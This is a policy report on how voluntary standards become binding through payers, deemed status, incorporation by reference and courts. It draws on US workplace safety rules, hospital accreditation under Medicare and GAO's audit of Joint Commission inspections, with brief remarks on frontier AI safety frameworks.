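# How voluntary standards become binding through private accreditors, and what this means for frontier AI

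## What it means for a voluntary standard to become binding

A voluntary standard is a written set of requirements or recommendations that no law obliges anyone to follow when it first appears. Professional associations, industry groups and international committees all write them. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) puts the catalogue of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) alone at over 24,000. Most standards stay voluntary, but some become binding, in law or in practice, because a government, payer, customer or court starts to hold organisations to them. American hospitals, clinical laboratories and software vendors have all faced standards that began as optional and became very hard to refuse, often with private bodies doing the inspecting. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, may be at an early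 stage of the same process. Their safety frameworks, which are published policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, began as voluntary documents.

### Standards, certificates and accreditors

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) describes a standard, in the plainest terms, as an agreed way of doing something. Technical standards specify things such as the shape of a connector or the procedure for a safety test. Management standards prescribe how a company organises itself, for instance how it handles risk or responds to incidents. Most standards come from committees at standards development organisations, where members negotiate until they reach consensus. A single firm's product can also become a standard merely because everyone uses it. Mueller and Yoo give the example of CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for running computations on its chips, which AI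 developers at one point could hardly do without.

Lawyers use the word "standard" in nearly the opposite sense from the one used here. They would call "drive reasonably" a standard, because it is open-ended and a judge applies it after the event, and they would call a speed limit a rule. The private standards in this report are much closer to what lawyers call rules.

Guidance is advice on how to do something well, and a reader can depart from it without failing any requirement. A single document often contains both requirements and guidance. American industry committees wrote many of their safety codes under the auspices of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which used "shall" for mandatory rules and "should" for advisory ones, and much litigation came to depend on which verb a code used.

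Conformity assessment is the general term for checking whether someone meets a standard. An attestation is a formal statement, by a company or its auditor, that the company meets stated requirements. Certification goes further, because a certifier examines a product, system or company and issues a certificate that it meets the standard. Third-party assurance is the broadest of these terms and covers any examination of a company's claims or practices by an outside body whose conclusion others can rely on.

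Accreditation has two meanings. In most industries, an accreditation body examines certifiers, auditors and test laboratories and approves them as competent to examine others, but never inspects ordinary companies itself. In health care, an accreditor inspects the hospital or clinical laboratory directly and declares that it meets the accreditor's standards. In both cases the accreditor vouches for an organisation's competence, whether a hospital's in treating patients or a certifier's in examining companies.

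| | Health care | Certification in other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Who undergoes inspection | Hospital or clinical laboratory | Company, product or management system |
| Who inspects | Accreditor | Certifier |
| Who approves the inspector | A government agency, where the law relies on the accreditor | Accreditation body |

### What an organisation loses by refusing

Whether a standard is binding depends on what an organisation loses by refusing to follow it. The standard binds in law if a public authority can fine, prosecute or shut down an organisation that refuses. It binds in practice if no authority can punish refusal but the organisation would lose payments, customers, its market or legal protection. If the organisation would lose nothing that matters to it, the standard is still voluntary, however many firms follow it.

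Whether a rule has legal force does not determine how much an organisation stands to lose by not complying. American workplace safety rules in the 1970s were legally binding, but Harter's 1977 article *In Search of OSHA* put the average fine at around $600 for a serious violation and around $25 for a lesser one. Harter, a lawyer who had co-chaired President Ford's task force on the workplace safety agency, thought it logical for a company to do nothing until an inspector arrived. Harter did not oppose mandatory rules but complained that these ones irritated businesses without putting any pressure on them. By contrast, a hospital that drops out of Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older people, breaks no law but can lose a large part of its income.

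A voluntary standard can come to bind by six routes.

- Condition of payment. A payer, public or private, refuses to pay anyone who does not meet the requirements. Organisations remain free to decline, provided they can live without the money. Example: a US hospital must meet the Conditions of Participation, the federal health and safety requirements, before Medicare will pay it.
- Deemed status. The government keeps its own requirements but treats an organisation that a private accreditor has approved as meeting them. The private standard becomes the usual way of satisfying the public one. Example: Medicare accepts a recognised accreditor's approval of a hospital.
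- Incorporation by reference. A legislature or agency cites a private document in a law or regulation, and the cited text acquires legal force. Example: private standards cited in the US workplace safety rules have "the same force and effect" as the rules around them, under OSHA's *Incorporation by reference*.
- Private contract. A customer or a commercial network writes the standard into its terms of business. Whoever breaks it faces contractual penalties or loses the business, and the state's only part is to enforce the contract. Example: payment card companies require shops that take cards to follow a common data security standard.
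- Evidence of reasonable care. In a negligence suit the injured person must show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have, and can point to a published standard that the defendant ignored. The jury need not treat the standard as decisive, but the defendant has some explaining to do. Example: a worker who fell from a scaffold produces an industry standard that recommends guardrails.
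- Presumption of conformity or safe harbour. Under a presumption of conformity, the authorities presume that whoever follows a recognised standard complies with the law until someone shows otherwise. A safe harbour gives legal protection to those who follow a named standard or process. Other ways of complying stay open, usually with more to prove. Example: the EU AI Act attaches such a presumption to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request.

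The routes can combine, and a government can use one of them badly. The clearest case is US workplace safety, where the government made hundreds of private standards binding at once and then spent years undoing part of the result.

### "Should" and "shall" in US workplace safety

In 1970 Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) within the Labor Department. Congress wanted the agency to have rules at once, but the ordinary rulemaking procedure, in section 6(b) of the Act, was slow. The Secretary of Labor could first consult an advisory committee, then had to publish a proposal, take written comments for thirty days, and hold a hearing if someone objected and asked for one. Section 6(a), reproduced in OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards*, directed the Secretary for two years to adopt "any national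 consensus standard" without those steps, unless he found that it would not improve anyone's safety or health.

The Act's definition of a national consensus standard provided a justification for the shortcut. In the wording that OSHA publishes, a document had to come from a nationally recognised standards body, under procedures that allowed diverse views to be considered and showed that the people affected had reached "substantial agreement" on adopting it. Their agreement took the place of the public comment that Congress was waiving. The Senate committee explained in its report, quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Marshall v. Union Oil Co* (1980), that industry already knew these standards and that they would immediately provide a nationwide minimum, even if they were not as effective or up to date as one might like. Harter pointed out that the committee also said in the report that many of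 the standards represented "merely the lowest common denominator" of what private groups would accept.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act took effect on April 28, 1971. On May 29, the Labor Department published a package of standards drawn mainly from ANSI and the National Fire Protection Association. In the preamble to OSHA's *National Consensus Standards and Established Federal Standards*, Secretary James Hodgson assured employers that the package contained only the mandatory provisions of the private standards. He wrote that the advisory provisions were worth following but that he had not adopted them.

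The Secretary of Labor had adopted quite a few "should" provisions. Some went into the regulations word for word. In others, including a rule on scaffold guardrails, the department's editors changed "should" to "shall". Still more came in through private documents that the regulations incorporated by reference. OSHA's *Revocation of Advisory and Repetitive Standards* (1984) describes all of these, along with the agency's position at the time that employers had to comply with every provision, whether it used "should" or "shall".

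Harter also found that the editors often cut the words that limited a standard to particular circumstances. An industry standard had warned men who cut ice on ponds not to put that ice in their drinks, because it was likely to be contaminated; the federal version forbade employees in general to put ice in drinking water. The ladder standard was really a 22-page manufacturing specification that included the Latin names of acceptable woods. When these standards were advisory, a company could disregard the ones that were obsolete or that contradicted each other. Mueller and Yoo, who want private standards to govern AI, argue more generally that people must adopt a binding specification whatever its shortcomings, but adopt a voluntary one only if they are convinced of its worth. The 1971 package is good evidence for their argument, though the standards' private origin did not make them good.

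Employers challenged the citations, and the appeals courts sided with them. In *Usery v. Kennecott Copper Corp* (10th Cir. 1977), an experienced repairman at a Utah copper smelter had fallen in November 1974 after hooking a six-foot plank, with no guardrail, to the side of a vat to reach a leak ten or eleven feet up. Under the federal rule, guardrails "shall" be installed on platforms above ten feet; the ANSI text it came from used "should". An administrative law judge fined the company $350, but the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, the independent body that hears employers' challenges, threw out the citation.

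The Secretary argued on appeal that the change of verb was a formality, because the Act already obliged employers to comply with whatever standards he issued, even if the wording was advisory. The judges disagreed because Congress had relaxed the usual safeguards only for standards that the affected parties had already examined and agreed to, and those parties had agreed to a recommendation. The Secretary could copy the ANSI text exactly or go through the full procedure. He did neither, so the rule was unenforceable.

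The Third Circuit faced a harder version of the problem in *Marshall v. Pittsburgh-Des Moines Steel Company* (1978). OSHA had cited two steel companies over cranes with unguarded moving parts or exposed electrical equipment. The provisions on guarding used "shall" in both the ANSI code and the regulations. But under a clause in the code's introduction, older equipment "should be modified" to conform unless that was uneconomic, and the department had copied this clause too. It had changed the verb to "shall" in May 1971, then back to "should" in August. So for every crane built before August 31, 1971, one "should" in an introductory clause governed the duties worded "shall".

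The judges accepted that the Secretary had meant the clause to be mandatory. To find out what ANSI's drafters had meant, they compared the clause with eight other ANSI rules that had an exception attached. Seven used "shall" or "shall not", and the eighth was advisory throughout. The drafters evidently knew the difference between mandatory and advisory wording. Since they had never agreed that owners must modify old cranes, the Secretary could not use the shortcut to require it, and the judges held that the Act's protective purpose did not excuse the omission. They treated changing a verb's meaning the same as replacing the verb, which is what had happened in the guardrail rule.

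The human consequences of the error are clearest in the *Union Oil* case, where a worker had died in a fall from a platform with a missing midrail. The company's only defence before the administrative law judge was that the Secretary had adopted the guardrail rule improperly, and it won. The Ninth Circuit also allowed employers to raise that defence years after the rule came out, reasoning that expecting them to comb through all the industry standards at the outset would have been burdensome. Two years earlier, the Eighth Circuit had refused to hear a similar procedural challenge to a different set of safety rules, so the courts disagreed about when employers could raise such challenges.

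None of these judges ruled out turning a recommendation into a duty. The Secretary could have made every "should" mandatory under section 6(b), as the Third Circuit told him. The decisions interpret a particular statute, but their reasoning applies more widely. People who agree to advice may not have agreed to an obligation, and a lawmaker who relies on their consent can bind them only to what they agreed to. The same would be true of a safety framework that an AI company wrote on the understanding that the company could change it.

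OSHA also tried to use the advisory "should" provisions as evidence. The Act's general duty clause requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" likely to cause death or serious harm, and the agency used the provisions to prove that a hazard was recognised, much as an injured plaintiff might in a negligence suit. The Review Commission blocked this as well, ruling that OSHA could not cite an employer under the general duty clause for a hazard while a "should" standard covering it remained on the books. OSHA therefore had to delete the unenforceable provisions before it could enforce anything against those hazards.

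OSHA cleaned up its standards in two rounds. In 1978 it cut 928 provisions that it considered unneeded or unrelated to safety, about a tenth of its standards by word count, according to Labor Secretary Ray Marshall's account of his term, *The Labor Department in The Carter Administration* (1981). Time magazine picked out a requirement for hinged, open-front toilet seats and a ruling on black streaks in the hemlock used for ladders. That round dealt with trivial rules. OSHA did not address the advisory wording until February 1984, when it revoked 153 of the 194 provisions it had proposed to delete, including the guardrail "shall".

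OSHA kept the other 41 provisions, either because employers relied on them for guidance or because a mandatory provision made no sense without them, but acknowledged that it still could not enforce them. Of 58 public comments on the plan, 22 were broadly in favour and 18 opposed. Twelve of the opponents, including the Phillips Petroleum Company, wanted the agency to turn the recommendations into enforceable duties through the ordinary procedure. OSHA expected to do that eventually, and 78 of the 194 provisions belonged to standards already due for revision. But speakers at the workshop that Narayanan and colleagues summarised said that a new OSHA rule can take 10 to 12 years.

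Old private standards stay in the law after the bodies that wrote them have withdrawn or replaced them, partly because OSHA can enforce only the edition named in its regulations until it publishes a notice adopting another. ANSI withdrew its 1942 specification for drinking fountains in 1972, but OSHA's regulations still cited it when the agency proposed, in *Safety and health standards*, to drop the recommendations, which were by then more than 60 years old. As late as July 2025, OSHA was proposing to remove a colour code for marking physical hazards that had come in with the 1971 package.

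### Three questions for every case

Workplace safety shows what made a set of private standards binding, and how a mistake at that step can leave them unenforceable. It is less useful for understanding private inspection, because OSHA's inspectors were government employees. In hospitals, laboratories and much of the software industry, private bodies did the inspections and often wrote the standards too. Each case therefore raises three questions: what made the standard binding, whether inspections found what they should have, and who checked the inspectors.

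Evidence on the quality of inspections is scarce, since an inspector's own pass rate proves little. The best evidence comes from a second inspection by someone else. In health care, the government conducts validation surveys, which test an accreditor's work by inspecting organisations it has already accredited. Where certifiers do the inspecting, an accreditation body usually checks their work. Narayanan and colleagues recommended in 2023 that the US government commission an independent study on designating such bodies for AI, so that different certifiers would apply the same standard in the same way.

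## Hospitals: from a surgeons' checklist to a condition of Medicare payment

Hospital accreditation in the United States grew out of the American College of Surgeons' trouble in choosing its members. The College, founded in 1913, judged applicants for fellowship by their case records. In its first three years it rejected 60 percent of applicants because their records were too poor to show whether they were competent, according to McGeary's *Medicare Conditions of Participation and Accreditation for Hospitals*, a history written for the Institute of Medicine. Surgeons depended on their hospitals for good records, so the College turned its attention to the hospitals.

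Ernest Codman, a Boston surgeon and member of the College, had complained since 1910 about the state of hospital records. He wanted hospitals to follow up their patients, find out whether the treatment had worked and learn from the failures. In its founding year, the College made him chairman of its committee on hospital standardisation, according to *The "Minimum Standard" Document*, by the College's archivists.

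### The Minimum Standard

The document that came out of this work, the Minimum Standard, fitted on one page and contained five requirements.

- The hospital's doctors had to form an organised medical staff.
- Only licensed medical school graduates who were competent, ethical and of good character could belong to it.
- The staff had to adopt rules, with the approval of the hospital's governing body, that provided for meetings at least once a month and regular reviews of patient care in each department.
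- The hospital had to keep a complete record of every patient, including condition on discharge, follow-up and, if the patient died, any autopsy findings.
- It had to have at least a clinical laboratory and an X-ray department.

Codman had wanted hospitals to measure results, but the College asked only for the staff, meetings and paperwork needed to do so. A visiting inspector could check most of these quickly, though a hospital could have all of them and still treat its patients badly.

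Only 89 of the first 692 hospitals inspected passed, about 13 percent. The College announced the total but burned the list of names to keep it from the press. *75 Years of Accreditation Reflect a Surgical Legacy* (Jacobs, 2026) dates the start of the inspections to 1918, while McGeary dates it to 1919. The College's governing board did not formally adopt the Minimum Standard until December 20, 1919, so the inspectors probably used an earlier version.

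Hospitals improved quickly after that. In a 1931 address, the president of the American College of Surgeons reported that 93 percent of the hospitals in the original survey met the standard, and he credited the education of hospital boards, doctors and the public. He was reporting on his own organisation's programme, but McGeary describes similar progress, with the share of hospitals that had an organised medical staff rising from 20 percent to 90 percent by 1935. By 1941 the College had added 16 standards on buildings, equipment and administration. By 1950 nearly 3,300 hospitals met the Minimum Standard, more than half of the country's hospitals.

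No law or payer had required any of this. Approval brought a hospital prestige, and surgeons who hoped for fellowship in the College had a reason to want good records where they worked. But hospitals could survive without approval, and nearly half of American hospitals still did.

### The Joint Commission on Accreditation of Hospitals

By mid-century the College could no longer afford to inspect several thousand hospitals by itself. The American Hospital Association offered to take over the programme, and the American Medical Association, which did not want hospital administrators in charge, made a rival offer. After months of negotiation, the three organisations and the American College of Physicians founded the Joint Commission on Accreditation of Hospitals in 1951. Jacobs also lists the Canadian Medical Association among the founders. The Commission began accrediting hospitals in 1953.

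The Joint Commission kept the College's approach. Hospitals volunteered for inspection, health professionals agreed on the minimum standards, and surveyors kept their findings confidential and gave advice as well as verdicts. At first, staff from the College and the American Medical Association did the inspections, but in 1961 the Commission began hiring its own surveyors, and in 1964 it began charging hospitals a fee. By the time Congress took up Medicare, the Commission also had ten pages of standards.

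The medical and hospital associations also controlled the accreditor's board, and hospitals paid the accreditor to judge them. This mattered little until federal money depended on accreditation, which had previously been only a mark of distinction.

### Why Congress turned to a private accreditor

Congress created Medicare on July 30, 1965, and hospital benefits were to begin on July 1, 1966, so the government had eleven months to decide which hospitals it would pay. McGeary explains why the drafters rejected relying on state licences, federal inspectors or accreditation alone.

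State licensing was too uneven. Fewer than a dozen states had regulated hospitals before the Second World War. In 1965 Delaware still did not license them, and Ohio and Wisconsin licensed only maternity care. Only 37 states inspected hospitals every year. Nearly all state programmes emphasised fire safety and sanitation, and fewer than 30 looked at medical staffing. Worthington and Silver, two lawyers who worked on the health problems of the poor, added in their 1970 critique, *Regulation of Quality of Care in Hospitals*, that states often worded their rules as recommendations and paid too little to attract qualified inspectors.

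Limiting Medicare to accredited hospitals would have shut out too many of them. In 1965 the Joint Commission accredited 4,308 of the country's 7,123 hospitals, or 60 percent, and these had 66 percent of the beds. The other 2,800 or so were mainly small rural hospitals and for-profit ones. Congress wanted every older person to be able to use the new insurance, but in some places the only hospital was unaccredited.

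Federal policymakers also did not want a national licensing programme with federal inspectors. Worthington and Silver describe a similar reluctance in 1946, when Congress left operating standards in the federal hospital construction programme to the states to allay fears of federal control. Policymakers had a promise to keep as well, because congressmen and administration officials had been assuring hospitals since 1961 that accredited ones would qualify for Medicare automatically.

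The Senate Finance Committee gave a more high-minded explanation in its report on the bill, *Social Security Amendments of 1965* (1965). It presented the conditions as support for the accrediting bodies' efforts to improve care, reasoning that if Medicare paid for care below the generally accepted level, hospitals would have less incentive to maintain high standards. The committee also said the link to the Joint Commission would assure hospitals that they had to meet only "professionally established conditions".

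### Deemed status and what it left out

In *Public Law 89-97* (1965), Congress defined a hospital for Medicare's purposes by eight numbered requirements. The first seven were to treat inpatients under the supervision of physicians, keep clinical records, have bylaws for its medical staff, put every patient under a physician's care, provide nursing around the clock, review whether its patients needed to be there, and hold a state licence if its state issued them. The eighth was to meet any other requirements the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare found necessary for patients' health and safety. The Secretary used this power to write most of the detail in the Conditions of Participation.

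A hospital with Joint Commission accreditation was "deemed to meet" all of these requirements except the review of patients' need for care. For those requirements, it did not have to show the government anything else, and the Secretary could not decide otherwise. The Senate Finance Committee said such hospitals would be "conclusively presumed" to comply. That is stronger than a presumption of conformity, which the authorities can rebut.

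Congress gave this automatic status only to the Joint Commission. Any other national accreditor, including the American Osteopathic Association, which accredited osteopathic hospitals, first had to satisfy the Secretary that its approval gave "reasonable assurance" of compliance. The Secretary could accept an accreditor's approval for some requirements and not for others. He recognised the osteopathic programme in 1966.

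Utilisation review, the review of patients' need for care, stayed outside the arrangement because the Joint Commission did not yet require it. A committee that included at least two physicians had to check whether admissions and long stays were medically necessary, which protected Medicare's budget as well as its patients. The Commission adopted its own standard in December 1965, and the Secretary could have accepted it as sufficient. But the Social Security Administration's *History of SSA During the Johnson Administration 1963-1968* reports that accredited hospitals still had to submit their plans to the government. Only about 1,000 hospitals had such committees before Medicare, and by 1968 all of the nearly 7,000 participating hospitals did. The spread of these committees is the clearest example in the record of what a condition of payment could do in three years, though the agency admitted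 that many of them had little experience and that much remained to be done.

Psychiatric and tuberculosis hospitals faced a different rule. They needed Joint Commission accreditation and also had to satisfy the Secretary about their records and staffing, because Congress did not want to pay for merely custodial care. Accreditation was close to a legal condition of payment for these hospitals, although a separate unit within one could qualify by meeting equivalent requirements.

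Accreditation also did not establish that a hospital complied with civil rights law. Under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a hospital that took Medicare money could not segregate patients or turn them away because of race. In July 1967, about 55 hospitals that met the other conditions were still outside Medicare because they lacked civil rights clearance. The Social Security Administration believed that roughly 100 more had not applied for the same reason.

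### A ceiling as well as a way in

Congress limited the Secretary's power to add health and safety requirements, which could not be "higher than the comparable requirements" that the Joint Commission set for accreditation. The Senate Finance Committee said, for example, that the Secretary could require hospitals to have committees that re-examined organs removed in surgery, as the profession considered necessary, but could not go above the level the profession had established.

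A hospital could therefore get into Medicare by meeting the Joint Commission's standards, and Congress had barred the government from demanding more of any hospital, accredited or not. The Commission described its 1965 standards as the minimum needed for an acceptable level of quality.

The cap had one exception. A state could ask the Secretary to set higher requirements for its own hospitals, and if a state already demanded more of hospitals that treated welfare patients, the Secretary had to demand the same for Medicare. Accredited hospitals had to meet these extra requirements too. In June, the Senate committee had described the cap as covering even requirements that a state requested, but the law Congress enacted in July contains the exception.

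OSHA's rules cite fixed editions of private standards, but the Medicare law named the Joint Commission without specifying an edition of its standards. Whenever the Commission revised them, the new version applied to deemed status and also changed the cap, without any action by Congress or the Secretary. This avoided the problem of obsolete rules, but it also let the associations behind the Commission change what the government was allowed to require.

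The officials who drafted the Conditions of Participation stayed within the limit. Their 16 conditions, divided into about 100 standards, all dealt with areas the Joint Commission already covered, except for utilisation review. The Commission also had a representative among the outside consultants who commented on the drafts. Most of the wording was qualitative, such as "adequate" staffing and "qualified" personnel. McGeary attributes this to the limit, the tight schedule and the limited state of knowledge. Two Public Health Service advisers on the project, Cashman and Myers, conceded in 1967 that such standards "define a certain capacity for quality and not quality itself". As in 1919, the standards left out Codman's idea of measuring results.

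In August 1966 the Joint Commission decided to replace its minimum standards with standards set at the best that hospitals could achieve. Its leaders felt that the government had usurped the Commission's role as guarantor of the minimum. The manual it published in 1970 had 152 pages of standards. This raised the cap on the federal requirements a long way, but the government did not substantially revise its own conditions until 1986. The cap therefore explains why the federal requirements started low, but not why they stayed low.

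Congress removed the cap in 1972, after complaints about the Commission's inspections. It did not remove the Commission's automatic status until 2008, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. The Commission now needs fixed-term approval from the agency that runs Medicare. The current approval, which CMS (2025) announced in June 2025, runs from July 2025 to July 2030.

### The state inspection route

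A general hospital that did not want accreditation could still join Medicare. The Secretary made agreements with state health agencies to inspect these hospitals against the Conditions of Participation, and the federal government paid the states for the work. If the state agency found that a hospital complied, the Secretary could accept it. Accreditation therefore stayed legally optional. Joining Medicare was also optional, but over 90 percent of the roughly 8,000 institutions that received application forms in February 1966 applied.

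State inspectors were often new to the job, the standards they applied were vague, and the government needed enough hospitals by July. It settled on a test of "substantial compliance". A hospital with deficiencies could join if they did not endanger patients or interfere with adequate care, and if it met the specific requirements in the statute and was making reasonable efforts to correct the deficiencies. A hospital that failed this test could still get special certification if excluding it would leave local people without access to care and its deficiencies did not endanger patients.

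McGeary reports that about 2,700 unaccredited hospitals had applied by the end of September 1966, and state inspectors judged that fewer than 8 percent could not meet the conditions. Inspectors in 18 states did not recommend rejecting any, while those in seven states recommended rejecting 20 percent or more. This suggests that inspectors varied in strictness at least as much as hospitals varied in quality. Of the 2,400 hospitals that the government certified, only 15 percent had no significant deficiencies. Another 1,556 had deficiencies they were supposed to correct, and 545 received special certification.

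These hospitals avoided the Joint Commission but still had to meet similar standards, since the Conditions of Participation covered much the same ground. Their inspections, however, were free. Decades later, administrators of unaccredited rural hospitals still overwhelmingly gave cost as their primary reason for staying out, according to a survey described in the National Health Policy Forum's *Hospital Oversight in Medicare*. The Joint Commission's fee for a small hospital was then $6,250 for three years, while the government paid for state inspections. Some administrators also said that accreditation had no value in their market. The Institute of Medicine's *Hospital Conditions of Participation in Medicare* (1990) similarly explains that many of these hospitals were the only ones in their area and saw no need for accreditation.

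Hospitals with competitors had more to lose by going without accreditation. According to the National Health Policy Forum, a hospital needed Joint Commission accreditation to get a residency programme approved. Many states accepted accreditation in place of their own licensing inspection, and some hospitals found that it helped them borrow money or negotiate with health plans. In 2003, 4,671 of 5,585 hospitals were accredited. Medicare made the federal conditions binding in practice for nearly all hospitals, but accreditation itself was binding mainly for those that needed residents, lenders or insurers.

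### Darling and the duty of care

Two months after Congress passed the Medicare law, the accreditation standards also acquired legal weight through a lawsuit. On November 5, 1960, 18-year-old Dorrence Darling broke his leg in a college football game. At Charleston Community Memorial Hospital in Illinois, the doctor on emergency call, John Alexander, put the leg in a plaster cast. Darling was soon in great pain, and his toes swelled, darkened and went cold. Alexander cut notches in the cast the next evening and split it open two days later, cutting the leg on both sides with the saw. Darling moved to a hospital in St. Louis on November 19, where surgeons amputated the leg below the knee. The doctor settled for $40,000, and the jury returned a verdict of $150,000 against the hospital, which the court reduced by the amount of the settlement.

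The hospital argued that only a licensed individual can practise medicine, so a hospital has no power over a doctor's treatment. It said it had to choose its doctors carefully and provide the care customary among hospitals in its community. Darling's lawyers replied that the hospital was licensed and accredited, and that the state licensing regulations, the accreditation standards and the hospital's own bylaws defined its duty. They argued that a hospital that broke these rules was liable for the injury that followed.

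In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court accepted neither position in full. It held that the jury could consider the accreditation standards, along with the regulations and bylaws. These had "much the same function" as evidence of custom, because they helped the jury decide what was feasible and what the hospital knew or should have known. But they "did not conclusively determine the standard of care", and the trial judge had not told the jury that they did.

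The court did not hold that breaking an accreditation standard is negligence in itself, and it did not treat custom as a defence. The judges quoted a 1932 opinion in which Judge Learned Hand warned that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting precautions, so following common practice does not prove reasonable care. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with a rule that accreditation protects a hospital from liability. Medicare, by contrast, treated the same accreditation as conclusive proof that a hospital was fit to be paid, although it was assessing the hospital in general and not what had happened to a particular patient.

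The judges also used the standards to answer the hospital's defence that treatment was solely the doctor's responsibility, and this may have been the standards' most important effect in the case. The profession's own accreditation rules gave hospitals certain responsibilities for patient care, so the judges inferred that the profession thought it desirable and feasible for hospitals to take them on.

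The court upheld the verdict on two grounds. The jury could reasonably have found that the hospital had too few trained nurses who could recognise and report the gangrene, and that it was negligent in failing to review Alexander's work or require a consultation. Under Illinois procedure one ground was enough, so the judges did not rule on the other accusations. The opinion therefore does not list the accreditation standards a hospital must follow to avoid liability.

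In *Frigo v. Silver Cross Hospital* (2007), the Illinois Appellate Court identified *Darling* as the origin of the idea that a hospital can be negligent as an institution. It held that patients can also sue a hospital for carelessly granting a doctor the right to operate there.

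## Hospitals after 1965: how well the private inspections worked

After 1965 Medicare paid accredited hospitals on the assumption that the Joint Commission's surveyors would catch any that fell short of the federal Conditions of Participation. By 2002 the Commission accredited 4,211 hospitals, which received about $98 billion of the $109 billion that Medicare spent on hospital care that year. In 1999 the federal health department's inspector general had concluded that the surveys were unlikely to detect patterns of poor care. Senator Charles Grassley and Representative Pete Stark later asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, to investigate. GAO's *Medicare* (2004) compared the Commission's findings with those of state inspectors who visited the same hospitals shortly afterwards.

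### Two inspections of the same hospital

The Joint Commission inspected each hospital every three years, with advance notice. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, had state health agencies do validation surveys at a sample of these hospitals within 60 days of the Commission's visit. State inspectors checked 22 Conditions of Participation, all except utilisation review, which accreditation does not cover. GAO counted only serious deficiencies, those where a hospital had failed a whole condition, such as nursing or infection control. At one Texas hospital that failed two conditions, staff had given an emergency patient an unexplained double dose of narcotics, and the patient later died.

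Because the Commission and the states inspected against different standards, pairs of CMS experts, such as nurses for patient care and engineers for buildings, compared their findings. The experts judged whether a problem the state found had probably existed when the Commission visited. They had no written protocol and relied on professional judgement. CMS then met the Commission to go over disputed cases. For 31 of the deficiencies from 2000, CMS gave GAO no comparison, so GAO's own analysts made one.

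State agencies completed 500 usable validation surveys in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. They found at least one serious deficiency in 157 hospitals, or 31 percent. The Joint Commission had missed the problem in 123 of the 157.

| | State inspectors found | Joint Commission also found | Joint Commission missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with a serious deficiency | 157 | 34 | 123 (78%) |
| All serious deficiencies | 241 | 74 | 167 (69%) |
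| Deficiencies in buildings and fire safety | 107 | 20 | 87 (81%) |
| Deficiencies in patient care | 134 | 54 | 80 (60%) |

The Commission did worst on buildings, probably because of how it inspected them. Since 1995 it had let hospitals assess their own compliance with the Life Safety Code, a fire safety standard, and write their own correction plans. Surveyors did not record remaining faults if the hospital was following a plan the Commission had approved. State agencies generally inspected fire safety separately. At one Alabama hospital in 2000, they found faults that the Commission had not reported: exits without emergency lighting, and fire alarms and extinguishers that had missed that year's required inspection.

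Few hospitals suffered any consequence from a Joint Commission inspection. In 2003, the last year of its old procedure, the Commission inspected 1,524 hospitals. It accredited 320 outright and 1,191 on the understanding that they would make improvements, gave 13 conditional accreditation, and did not move to deny accreditation to any. Its surveyors evidently found faults at most hospitals but hardly ever treated them as grounds for refusal.

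### The Joint Commission's objections

Dennis O'Leary, the Joint Commission's president, called the study "seriously flawed" in a letter that GAO printed with its findings. He pointed out that inspectors had checked 500 hospitals against 22 conditions each and found only 241 failures in 11,000 checks, so the hospitals had met 98 percent of the requirements. CMS also found this rate encouraging. But a hospital can endanger its patients by failing a single condition, and nearly a third of the hospitals had failed at least one.

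O'Leary also objected that GAO had counted the problems that only the states found and ignored those that only the Commission found. He had a point, because if a hospital has ten serious deficiencies and the Commission finds eight, which the hospital fixes within a month, state inspectors will then find only the other two and the Commission will appear to have missed everything. GAO replied that it had concentrated on the remaining problems because they showed why the government needed to oversee accreditation. That was a reasonable purpose, but the 78 percent figure therefore measures how often the Commission had missed a problem that was still there when the state arrived, not how many of a hospital's original problems it missed.

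The hospitals had known when the Commission would inspect them, yet within 60 days of the inspection, 157 of the 500 were failing a federal condition.

The Commission's other objections affect how large the gap is more than whether it exists. The Commission had applied a newer edition of the fire code than the state inspectors, who were still using the 1985 version, but CMS said it had allowed for this when matching the findings. CMS also calculated that in 68 percent of the hospitals where the Commission had missed deficiencies, the missed deficiencies were all in the buildings. That leaves about 40 hospitals where the Commission had missed a failure in patient care.

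State inspections were not a reliable benchmark either. Inspectors in California, Illinois and Ohio found serious deficiencies in more than 45 percent of their validation surveys, while those in Florida and New York found them in fewer than 10 percent and those in Louisiana found none. This could distort the results in either direction. Harsh state inspectors made the Commission look careless, but in Louisiana the comparison could not show that the Commission had missed anything, however badly it inspected there.

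GAO warned against projecting its figures onto all accredited hospitals. CMS started each year with a random draw but dropped states once they had filled their quota, so some hospitals were more likely than others to be selected.

### The rate of disparity

CMS judged accreditors by a different figure, the rate of disparity. To calculate it, CMS took the number of hospitals where state inspectors had found serious deficiencies, subtracted the number where the accreditor had found comparable ones, and divided the result by the number of hospitals in the whole sample. GAO instead divided by the number of deficient hospitals.

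- Rate of disparity: (157 − 34) / 500 = 24.6 percent
- GAO's figure: (157 − 34) / 157 = 78.3 percent

Both calculations use the same numerator, 123 hospitals. The rate of disparity is the share of all validation surveys that found a problem the Commission had missed. GAO's figure is the share of deficient hospitals where the Commission had missed the problem.

The rate of disparity is GAO's figure multiplied by the share of hospitals that were deficient, 31.4 percent. An accreditor can therefore lower its rate by missing fewer problems or by having fewer deficient hospitals. It is somewhat fair to credit an accreditor for having fewer deficient hospitals, since keeping them in good order is much of its job, but its surveyors may have had nothing to do with the hospitals' condition. GAO gave two examples, each with 200 validation surveys and an accreditor that catches 30 percent of the deficient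 hospitals. The rate of disparity is 35 percent if 100 hospitals are deficient and 17.5 percent if 50 are.

The difference mattered because CMS reviewed an accreditor's approval when its rate reached 20 percent. A CMS official told GAO that this threshold had no empirical basis and reflected what the agency thought Congress would accept. The rate cannot exceed the share of sampled hospitals that are deficient, so an accreditor can miss every deficient hospital and still avoid a review if those hospitals make up less than 20 percent of the sample. In one of GAO's examples, an accreditor misses all 14 deficient hospitals in a sample of 79, and its rate of 18 percent still counts as satisfactory. In the 2000–2002 sample, the Joint Commission could have missed 99 of the 157 deficient hospitals, or 63 percent, and stayed under the threshold.

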